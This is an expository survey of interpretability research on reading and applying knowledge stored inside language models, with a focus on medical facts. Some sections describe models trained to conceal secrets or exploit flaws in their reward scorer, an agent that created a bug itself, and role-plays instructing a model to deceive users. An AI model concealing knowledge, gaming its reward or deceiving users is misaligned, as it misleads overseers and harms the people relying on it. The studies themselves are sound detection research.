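Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. It can do so using any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could set p(x⁺) to 1 and p(x⁻) to 0 if the question mentions a drug, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, but the probe can't tell which answer to a medical question is correct.

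The proof shows that such probes exist but not that CCS would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and applied CCS to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes instead separated the reviews by which word had been added. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. CCS then mostly recovered Alice's opinion. In medicine, CCS might likewise recover official guidance instead of the truth, and so might a model trained on its own labels.

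### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Labels don't remove this danger if people can check only some of what a model knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. A short introduction with the same title, by the research group EleutherAI, points out that asking the model is not enough, because the model may imitate human errors or have learned to deceive.

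Suppose a model predicts how patients respond to treatment, and from millions of records it has learned of a dangerous drug interaction that no doctor has noticed. Researchers train a *reporter*, a second system that takes the model's activations and answers questions in plain language. They can train it only on questions that doctors can check. For a question q, let M(q) be the answer according to what the model knows and H(q) the answer a doctor would believe. If doctors are right about all the training questions, then

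M(q) = H(q) = the correct label

for every one of them. A reporter that has learned to give M(q) and one that has learned to give H(q) both make no errors, so the training data cannot tell them apart. They differ only on questions like the undiscovered interaction, where the second reporter would say that the drugs are safe together. More questions of the same kind would not help. If the doctors had mislabelled a few, the second reporter would even score better, because it would repeat their mistakes.

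A linear probe is too simple to work out for itself what a doctor would believe, which lowers the risk that it reports those beliefs. But language models may already represent people's beliefs in a form that a probe can read, as happened on a small scale with Alice's opinion of the film reviews.

### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for part of the problem. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, using 12 sets of questions.

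Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts only. In those prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two differ in Bob's prompts. They measured how much of the performance gap a probe recovered, as in weak-to-strong generalisation, but with AUC instead of accuracy.

The floor of the gap is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

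Probes could read the right answer from the models' activations even when the models gave the wrong one, mostly in the middle layers. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's output instead. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, as its inventors intended.

This is encouraging, but the hard case from 2021 is more difficult than these experiments. Here a probe could go wrong by predicting what the model would say, but not by predicting what a mistaken person would believe, because no such belief matched the training labels. The mistakes were also simple rules the models learned in a brief extra round of training, and a misconception absorbed from thousands of web pages may be harder to separate from the facts. On science questions, the set closest to medicine, the best method recovered only 40%, although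 that figure is uncertain because the models barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

### Readable information and used information

Even if a probe reliably reads the truth from a model's activations, the model may not use that information when it writes an answer. To show that it does, researchers have to rule out that the probe's success comes from the probe itself or the data, and then test whether changing the information changes the model's behaviour.

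As a control, Mishra and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels. These got an average AUC of 0.488, about chance, so the real probes' performance did not come just from having thousands of weights to fit. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million probes with random weights and found that ones that separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well were fairly common. An AUC somewhat above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a special direction. In another control, on TruthfulQA, Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction from the answers alone, without the questions, and it kept 96% of its accuracy. This suggests that the direction mostly detects something in the answer's own text, which has little to do with whether the answer fits the question.

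For the second part, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and watch what the model does. Ying and colleagues tried this on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

D = log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q)

before and after adding a truth direction in layer 15. Directions specific to one subject raised D by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction, which had been the better one for reading truth across subjects, lowered D by 0.07. It may have done harm because it mixed factual truth with signals about agreeing with the user. Another possibility is that a probe can assemble a general direction out of specialised ones, and only the specialised ones affect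 the output.

The same study found five truth directions at right angles to one another, each of which classified statements well across subjects. Because the information can be read from several directions, a probe can easily pick out one that the model does not use. Mallen and colleagues found that directions computed by subtracting averages influenced the models' answers much more than those from logistic regression, although both recovered nearly the same share of the gap.

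An intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret, since the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or pushed the activations too weakly. The interventions in Ying and colleagues' test also had small effects, mostly strengthening answers the model was already likely to give and doing little where it was more likely to give the wrong one. A direction with no influence on the output can still help people flag false medical claims, but pushing the activations along it would not correct those claims.

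## Translating activations into words

A probe trained to separate true medical claims from false ones can't show that a model has linked a patient's rash to measles, because nobody trained it to detect that link. Cotra worried that people using transparency tools might not know what to look for. Methods that describe an activation in open-ended language could help, if their descriptions are reliable.

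### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to convert its input into an internal code and then rebuild the input from that code. A *sparse autoencoder* takes in one activation vector h and approximates it as

h ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_m d_m.

The vectors d_i, called features, and the constant b are the same for every text, and only the amounts a_i change. Training favours a close match but penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the amounts are zero. For a note about a penicillin allergy, the output might be 4 units of feature 812, 2.5 units of feature 30,417 and nothing else (these numbers are invented).

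Such an output means little until someone labels the features. A person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. There can be millions of features, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models instead. Many features matched recognisable things, such as concepts, named entities and grammatical patterns. Unlike the J-lens, the method isn't restricted to concepts that fit into a single token.

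In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out two weaknesses. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the features need not be understandable. A label can also accurately predict when a feature will be active but describe something that only tends to occur alongside it. For example, a feature labelled "measles" might respond to any childhood rash.

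Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders fell in 2025, when they did poorly in practical use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results and lowered the research's priority. It also cites a paper that found simpler methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. The work has continued on a smaller scale, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variant of sparse autoencoder.

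### Decoders that answer questions

A language model can also learn to take in activations and answer questions about them in ordinary English. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced a way to train such a decoder. The training needs activations for which the right answers are already known. *LatentQA* gets them by giving the model under study an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and recording its activations during the conversation. The decoder then learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone. Another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). It is uncertain how well such a decoder handles activations unlike those it was trained on.

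Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied data, about a million examples in all. Besides questions about instructions, these included yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The resulting *activation oracle* takes in one or more activations and any question, and gives out a written answer. The question contains a placeholder for each activation v, and after the second layer the program adds v to the oracle's own vector h at that position, rescaled to the same length:

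h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

One of their tests comes close to the problem of stored medical knowledge. They trained models on 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, a favourite sport and four other attributes. A model then processed only "My name is" and a person's name, and the oracle had to answer questions about that person from the activations. With the open models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a decoder without this training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. So the oracle recovered some facts that were only in the parameters. But the open models themselves were right more than 80% of the time when asked open-ended questions directly. They dropped almost to chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the activations represented the facts robustly.

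Oracles often guess wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. They can also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case a person could learn as much by reading the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks the descriptions added no information beyond the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce these problems by training on questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, chosen so that the text so far did not reveal the answer. This and some technical changes raised the oracle's score on their own tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often invented details. Asking the same question several times helps to catch this. On a test with secret words, single answers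 were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight out of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only about a fifth of cases.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle has to be trained on questions with known answers, and its user has to think of the right question. Anthropic published a method in May 2026 that requires neither training questions with known answers nor a question from the user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an autoencoder whose code is English text instead of numbers.

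A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes in one activation and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* takes in only this description and produces a vector. Training makes the vector as close as possible to the original activation, by minimising

average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where z is a description the verbalizer has written for activation h, and AR(z) is the vector the reconstructor makes from it. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, as Ma and Hewitt's model did with trivia questions, and earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is.

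This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. Early versions sometimes produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked it to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these descriptions, then used a penalty to keep the verbalizer from drifting too far from their style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies do not seem to have developed a private code.

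The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Scores reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first round of training, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

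The descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. For Opus 4.6, a reader given only the description could answer 86% of questions about the text correctly, up from 83%. A model with access to the whole text would probably do well on these questions too, so the results show that an NLA conveys information but not that it reveals anything hidden.

In a more revealing example, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had started the second. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the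 difference to the model's activation at that point. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but it shows that the description had picked up something the model was using.

### False and invented descriptions

The same description also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about people, places and other entities 28%, and claims about details 24%. False claims were usually related to the text. For a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

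Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it less likely that the reinforcement learning encourages the verbalizer to make things up, because the rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout. Deleting true claims from a description also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. They are more worried that the verbalizer, which is a full language model, could draw its own inferences and describe something the activation does not contain. They advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

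Later studies are less reassuring about training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the original text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. However, a separate language model could use these descriptions, without the text, to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Part of the explanation is that unsupported claims can be true. If a model inferred measles from a list of symptoms and the NLA reported this, a judge might mark the claim as unsupported because the word "measles" was not in the text.

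A more extreme experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how little reconstruction depends on accuracy. The researchers began training an NLA for a small Qwen model on deliberately false descriptions. By the end of training, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still wrong. Even in the normal NLA, the share of accurate claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a decent reconstruction. They may also have been false in consistent ways that the reconstructor learned to interpret.

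Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good reconstruction shows only that a description *identifies* an activation, as a name might, not that it explains what the activation does. The rhyme experiment provides somewhat stronger evidence because changing the description changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. Most claims in most descriptions have not been tested this way.

### Models with a secret

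Researchers need to know what a model has learned but does not state before they can test whether any of these methods recover it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word was not in the training data, so each model had to infer it. Another language model that read only the hints guessed 95% of the words in at least one of ten attempts. With one guess per attempt, the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder each found 35% of the words. With five guesses per attempt, the logit lens found 75% and the sparse autoencoder found 55%.

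Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) added two kinds of secret: a coded instruction that the model followed but would not reveal, and the user's gender, which the model used in its advice but denied knowing. A small language model had to guess each secret with the help of different methods. In the first version of the study, internal methods did best for the secret word, and methods that used only the models' inputs and outputs did best in the other two settings. The researchers then found that their training had made the secret unrealistically prominent in the activations. After they corrected this by mixing unrelated conversations into the training, input-output methods did best in all three settings, with success rates above 90% for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The models in the May study were also trained without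 unrelated conversations, so its results for internal methods may be too favourable as well.

Internal methods still helped in those two settings, but a model can refuse to reveal its secret without first retrieving it, in which case the activations contain little for any method to find. Activation oracles did somewhat better when Karvonen and colleagues tried them on similar models. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and matched or beat the best input-output methods in two of the three settings.

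In a harder test of NLAs, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its replies, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive behind the habits. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. The texts used to train the NLA did not mention the flaws, but both of its halves began as copies of the model under investigation, so they had the relevant knowledge in their own parameters. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual habits but missed the motive.

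All these models had been trained to conceal something, whereas a model that fails to mention measles usually has not. The results therefore show what the methods can detect under controlled conditions more than how well they would work on medical questions.

### What a description could offer a patient

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the closest evidence on knowledge that a model has not learned to conceal. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This suggests that its activations contained information it could not use when asked directly. However, the verbalizer may have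 done some of the inference, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone.

In a second test, NLA descriptions had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Such descriptions could help a patient tell whether advice rests on medical evidence or on the wording of the question. Neither longer training nor an improved design helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint.

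Suppose a parent describes a child's fever and white spots inside the cheeks, and the model replies that it is probably a cold. If "measles" appears in descriptions of the activations at several points in the message, the parent has a good reason to ask about it. The parent would easily notice if a description mentioned a cough that wasn't in the message, but without medical training may not be able to tell whether a disease in the description comes from the model's activations or was added by the verbalizer. Even a faithful description could be medically wrong, because a model can represent a popular myth as readily as a fact. Question-answering decoders add the reporter problem, since people can train them only on answers that someone was able to supply.

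If "measles" does not appear, the parent learns very little. The NLA may have left it out, or the model may represent it in a layer or at a word that nobody examined. The model may also have stored the link between the spots and measles without retrieving it, as happens when a question lacks the right cue. All these methods would miss that link, because they describe only what is active while the model processes a particular text. Someone could give the model other texts about childhood rashes and examine those activations, but choosing texts that bring up the right disease is much like writing a good prompt, and it is hardest for a person who doesn't know which disease to suspect.

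## Changing the internals so that the knowledge is applied

Yudkowsky wanted people to read a model's medical knowledge and also to get the model to apply it in place of whatever other pattern was producing the answer. Researchers have tried to do this by changing a model's activations while it processes a question, and by changing its weights beforehand.

### Steering towards true answers

The simplest change to the activations is *steering*, which adds a chosen vector to them. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes it as

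h′ = h + α d,

where h is the activation at one layer and position, d is a vector of length 1 that points towards a concept or behaviour, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. A common choice for d is a difference between averages, as in the simpler kind of probe: the average activation for true statements minus that for false ones, for instance.

Suppose a forum pattern has put "Yes" one point ahead of "No" on the question about smoking in pregnancy, and each unit of d raises "No" by half a point relative to "Yes". With α = 4, "No" gains two points and ends up one point ahead, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as "Yes". Real effects are less regular because all the later layers also process the changed activation.

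Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make LLaMA 7B, a small base model, more truthful on TruthfulQA, the test of common myths. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head, and the best one correctly classified 83.3% of new answers as true or false. Probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, although random guessing would already give a probe 50% accuracy.

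They then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For every token of the answer, they added α σ θ to each head's output. Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is how widely the head's activations normally vary along θ, and α was 15. The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". LLaMA's score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Two assistants built on LLaMA improved more, Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%.

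A few hundred labelled examples were enough to find the directions, so steering is very unlikely to have taught the models the answers to all the other questions. Random directions had almost no effect. But part of the gain may come from a more cautious style, since Armstrong and colleagues found that a truth direction for TruthfulQA works nearly as well without the questions. A cautious style less easily explains why the steering directions also improved scores on tests they were not made for. LLaMA's score rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, where it only had to rank the right answer above a plausible false one.

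Steering also had drawbacks. As Li and colleagues increased α, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength the combined score fell. On ordinary web text, the typical probability that Vicuna gave to the right next token fell by about half. Putting labelled questions and answers from the same small part of TruthfulQA into LLaMA's prompt as examples worked better than steering, with a score of 49.5% against 43.5%. Doing both raised the score only to 51.4%.

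### Steering compared with prompts and further training

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a much broader comparison. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested how well different methods could detect each concept in a text and get a model to write about it while still following an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. These are averages for two Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters:

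| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Getting the model to use it (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training of all weights (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
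| Linear probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering, which is further evidence that a probe can find a direction the model doesn't use when generating text. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and label the features, the features steered almost as well as LoRA. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

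Prompting had an advantage in this test because anyone can ask a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but people can't ask as directly for a medical fact they don't know. The steering methods in the table don't remove this difficulty, because they also needed someone to name the concept and supply examples of it.

### When the first fact comes too late

Sometimes researchers know more precisely what has gone wrong inside a model. To complete "The antidote to the active ingredient of Tylenol is", a model has to identify the ingredient, paracetamol, and then retrieve its antidote, acetylcysteine. If it identifies paracetamol only in a late layer, the layers that could have supplied the antidote may already have run.

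In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from the database Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires getting from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, a model that also answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" may just associate her with the song. For each model, they then collected between 202 and 595 questions where it answered both halves correctly when asked separately but failed to combine the two facts to answer the full question.

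To find where a model identified Lennon, the researchers copied its activations into another prompt that led the model to name and describe what they represented. Lennon typically appeared at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, and Yoko Ono appeared at the end of the question in later ones. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model got the whole question right, and at layer 11.9 when it got it wrong. This supports the idea that the first fact can come too late, but the pattern was weaker in other models, and in two of the six the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier when the model answered wrong.

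Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures with *back-patching*. They recorded the activation h_s at a later layer s, ran the same question again, and put the recorded activation in place of the one at an earlier layer t:

h_t ← h_s, where t < s.

The layers after t then process information that had previously been available only after layer s. The method adds no facts and involves no training. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on where in the question it was applied, and about 57% for LLaMA 3 70B, the largest model.

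These figures count a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be luck. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which of the resulting answers is right, and a usable method would need some way to choose the layers in advance. The figures are therefore a best case, and Biran and colleagues do not consider the method practical yet. They expect that having the model write out its reasoning would be far more effective. Once it has written "The active ingredient is paracetamol", it can process "paracetamol" from the first layer onwards.

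Interventions can also reveal an ability that ordinary prompts don't yet bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) followed small image-generating models through training on artificial data. At certain points in training, changing a model's activations made it vary a concept in its images correctly before ordinary prompts could. They suggest that generative models in general may have such hidden abilities. Their results show that a failed prompt is weak evidence that an ability is absent, though they don't extend to medical facts in a language model.

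### Editing a fact in the weights

Steering has to be repeated for every answer, whereas an edit to the weights lasts. One kind of edit uses the way an MLP retrieves values. Let a be the list of amounts by which the layer multiplies its stored values when it processes "ampicillin", and let W be the matrix whose columns are those values, so that the layer's output is W a. To make the output o* instead, an editor can replace W with

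W′ = W + (o* − W a) aᵀ / (a · a).

Multiplying W′ by a gives exactly o*. For any other input, the output changes in proportion to how closely that input's list of amounts resembles a. The edit may therefore also affect amoxicillin, which is likely to activate many of the same values. Meng and colleagues used a more careful version of this edit to change facts in GPT models.

Some researchers have edited facts in a model's middle layers, where their tracing experiments had located them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this is a good way to choose a layer. They found that the layer where tracing located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. They also point out that a single successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the traces of a fact are stronger, that the edited part was necessary, or that another part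 would not have been a better choice.

A more basic limitation of editing is that the editor must already know the answer. To make a model name measles as the cause of Koplik spots, the editor has to supply "measles". Editing can therefore correct an error that a doctor has already found, but it doesn't help people learn anything new from the model.

### Steering on clinical tasks

Several studies from 2026 tried to turn medical information in a model's activations into better answers. The gains were small or absent.

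Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used 400 descriptions of patients and messages from patients, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144. A probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards with three methods in Qwen and one in Steerling-8B, a model designed so that people can switch named concepts on and off:

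| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, truth vector at normal strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, truth vector at ten times that strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, correction vector one layer earlier, at high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, 20 features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
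| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The two Qwen vectors came from subtracting the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones. The stronger truth vector produced the best result, a net gain of 15 cases. Steerling did no better with hazard concepts than with random ones. Changing the autoencoder features did not alter any answers. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change, but their autoencoder may also have been poor, since they trained it on only these 400 cases.

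They describe the difference between the probe and the answers as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. This compares an AUC with a detection rate, which measure different things, and it also overstates the gap. Doctors had invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was invented would have an AUC of about 0.83. The program that marked Qwen's answers looked for certain keywords, and a better version raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. About half of the misses may therefore have been adequate answers that the program marked wrongly, which leaves fewer real errors for steering to correct.

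Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors that are better evidence of unused knowledge. He had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of about 10,000 MedQA questions ten times. If at least six answers were right, he classed the wrong ones as "overthinking", because the model could usually answer the question but had gone wrong in a long chain of reasoning. These made up 31% of all wrong answers. A probe distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

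Liu tried 29 versions of steering on the 1,273 test questions, varying the vector, the layers and the strength, but none reliably improved accuracy. In the conditions he examined closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, and more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Pushing every answer along the direction that generally separates right reasoning from wrong lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

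He attributes this to the heavy overlap between the direction for these errors and directions the model needs for reasoning. The direction for refusing a request overlaps with them very little, and steering along it did work in the same model. This comparison covers only two directions, so it suggests a pattern but doesn't establish one. A small network trained to change each activation differently, instead of adding the same vector every time, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

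Methods that did not change the activations did better. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. Liu also used a probe to decide when the model should not answer. On the 60% of questions where the probe was most confident, the model's accuracy was 72.3%, about 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Even if nobody can correct the model's answer, a patient may benefit from knowing when to see a doctor instead.

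Researchers can also use a probe to decide when to intervene. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that prompting a model to continue reasoning with "Hmm" lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 36 points when done every time, but by only 0.6 points when done if a probe predicted an error. Interventions chosen this way brought modest gains at best, because many errors that a probe could detect remained uncorrected.

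Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, report the most favourable clinical results. They used hospital discharge notes that professional coders had assigned to one of 17 broad disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory. In 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, they computed a direction for each group from sparse autoencoder features. In a multiple-choice test, steering along the correct group's direction raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models, but by less than 2 points in the Gemma models.

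Three of the models then wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes each. Steering towards the right group of diseases produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct answers per hundred. Steering in random directions did not help, and steering towards a wrong group made the results worse, so the gain seems to come from the medical concept itself. However, an answer counted as correct if it belonged to the right group, which is a much less demanding test than naming the exact disease.

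The researchers also had to choose the right group before steering. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a hospital knows which department is using the model. A cardiologist could steer towards circulatory disease, but this would push the model in the wrong direction if the patient's chest pain came from the lungs. A patient at home has no department to go by. The same information can also go into the prompt. Telling the models they were specialists in the right field raised accuracy on the multiple-choice task by 2.9 to 11.2 points.

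Their results on location agree with those of Hase and colleagues. They could read the disease group almost equally well from nearly every layer, but in the Qwen models steering worked best between about 60% and 85% of the way through the network. In one model, steering there had more than ten times the effect it had in other layers where the group was just as easy to read.

Steering has had similar problems with medical images. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Several did about as well as random vectors, so a vector's label doesn't guarantee its effect.

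Other projects steer models away from a bad habit instead of towards a diagnosis. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) builds its vectors from pairs of answers to the same question. In one pair, the question is whether a record listing an allergy to the painkiller Percocet supports an allergy to naproxen. One answer sticks to the record and the other accepts the suggested allergy. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) tries to stop irrelevant features of clinical texts from influencing how a model classifies them. *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) proposes separate vectors for triage, summaries of research and advice to patients, on the grounds that models fail differently at each. This kind of steering may suit medicine better, because a developer can recognise deference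 without knowing the right answer to every question. It would still bring out only knowledge that the habit had kept out of the model's answers.

The studies by Basu, Liu, Vaidyanathan and their colleagues all used written cases and open models of at most 30 billion parameters. They don't show whether steering would improve the advice patients get from the leading assistants, which already make far fewer of these errors.

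### Training what a model would say if interrupted

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced *counterfactual reflection training*, which changes the weights by ordinary training, though the idea came from research on activations. Gurnee and colleagues had found that a model reasons flexibly with concepts it is ready to put into words. Training a model to mention certain concepts when interrupted might therefore also make it use those concepts when it is not interrupted.

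They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

1. They took 10,000 tasks, let the model start on each one, and stopped it at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
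4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

The model was trained only on the text of the reflections, not on how it carried out the tasks. During the tests, nobody interrupted it or asked it to reflect. One test used 27 long records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had created one itself. The model had to write a progress report, and a language model scored the report for dishonesty from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

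The other test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user. In one, the model played a medical consultant told to promote traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused the instruction and told the user about it.

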